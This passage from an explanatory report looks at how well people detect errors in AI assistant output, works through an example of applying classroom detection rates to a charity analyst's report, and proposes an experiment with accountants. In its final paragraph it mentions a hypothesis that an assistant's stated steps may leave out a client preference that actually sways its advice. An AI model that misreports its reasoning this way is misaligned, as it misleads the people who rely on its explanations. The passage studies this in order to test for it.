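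People at work can also choose what to check. An experiment that scores every answer equally gives a wrong date in a footnote the same weight as a wrong dose. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, a pharmacist double-checked a document because errors could lead to her suspension, while others did not check a social media post. Someone who misses ten harmless errors but catches the serious one has a poor detection rate but has still used the assistant well. This holds only if people recognise the risky cases, and some of the interviewees said they noticed their lapses only after something had gone wrong.

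The lack of a single right answer is a deeper problem, because it can leave the detection rate undefined. Aquarium tickets cost different amounts on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. In another task, one of these three participants saw that the agent had found five of six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people also changed their criteria as they watched the agent work. An experimenter can still count invented facts and calculation errors in such a task, but not every flaw that matters to the user.

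The general patterns found in education are safer to apply to open-ended use than the specific rates. Knowledge of the subject probably helps in any setting, and missing premises are probably harder to spot than contradictions. But the share of errors that people catch depends too heavily on the task to assume it would be the same in open-ended use.

### Carrying a classroom rate over to a report

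Suppose an analyst at a charity asks an assistant for a report on how towns have reduced food waste. The report contains 40 factual claims, 4 of them wrong. If she judged each claim as well as the engineering students judged physics solutions, she would catch 3.7 of the errors on average. The students also rejected 21 per cent of correct solutions, so she would doubt about 8 of the 36 true claims.

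That estimate rests on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| She examines all 40 claims | If she picks ten at random, she will catch about 0.9 errors |
| She knows as much about food waste as the students knew about basic physics | At the statistics learners' rate of 15 per cent, she will catch 0.6 errors |
| She can judge a claim from what she knows | Students could work out a physics answer, but she can't work out how many tonnes a town threw away |
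| Every error is in the text | The report may omit a town whose scheme failed, leaving no false sentence to find |
| Each claim is simply true or false | The "most successful" scheme depends on whether she cares about cost or tonnage |
| She follows up her doubts | With about 11 claims to look up, she may run out of time |

The statistics learners' rate already includes people who weren't looking, so multiplying it by the share of claims she examines would count inattention twice. With the engineering students' rate, the calculation has two separate parts:

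Errors caught = errors present × share of them that she examines × detection rate for those she examines

Choosing which claims to check can matter more than reading them carefully. If she examines only the ten claims that look riskiest, and three of the four errors are among them, she catches about 2.8 errors while reading a quarter of the claims. Studies that ask people to judge every item measure only the last term in the formula. Everyday use also depends on the middle term, for which there is much less evidence.

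### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would measure the same people in both settings. Researchers could recruit accountants and accounting students and give each person two tasks. One would be a quiz in which they judge short solutions, knowing that some are wrong. The other would be a work task in which they write a memo for a client with an AI assistant's help, with no mention of errors. Both tasks would contain the same kinds of planted flaws at the same rate, in different but equally difficult problems. Half the participants would write the memo first, because taking the quiz first could make people more alert to errors.

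To find out why the results differed, the researchers would give some groups a memo task with one feature of the quiz added: a request to judge each reply, immediate feedback, a shorter trace or a bonus for accuracy. Another group would see the assistant's answers without the steps. Without this group, the experiment could show that people check badly at work, but not whether the steps made a difference.

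The main score would come from counting the assistant's wrong claims that the writer kept in the memo and the right ones that the writer removed. These counts give the two acceptance rates needed to calculate d′ and c. Afterwards, participants would point out any faulty steps they remembered, which would help separate those who missed an error from those who noticed it and did nothing.

Average scores would show how much detection falls between the quiz and the memo. The correlation between the two scores would show whether people who do well on the quiz also do well on the memo. This correlation could be high even if everyone did worse on the memo, and a quiz could then still identify who needs help.

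With one judgement per person, detecting a drop from 80 to 60 per cent between two separate groups would take about 80 people in each. Measuring the same people twice should reduce that number. Testing whether accountants and students differ by 20 points in the size of their drop would take roughly four times as many people, which may be why such experiments are rare.

If accountants did as well on the memo without prompting as they did in the quiz, that would strongly support the checking view. A recovery in d′ when the assistant asked for a judgement would favour the assisted-checking view. If the steps made people keep more of the assistant's claims, both right and wrong, that would favour the persuasion view. The study could test the misreport view by having the client's request mention a preferred tax treatment that sways the assistant's advice but doesn't appear in its steps. Participants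 would then say whether they expected the same advice for a client with a different preference.
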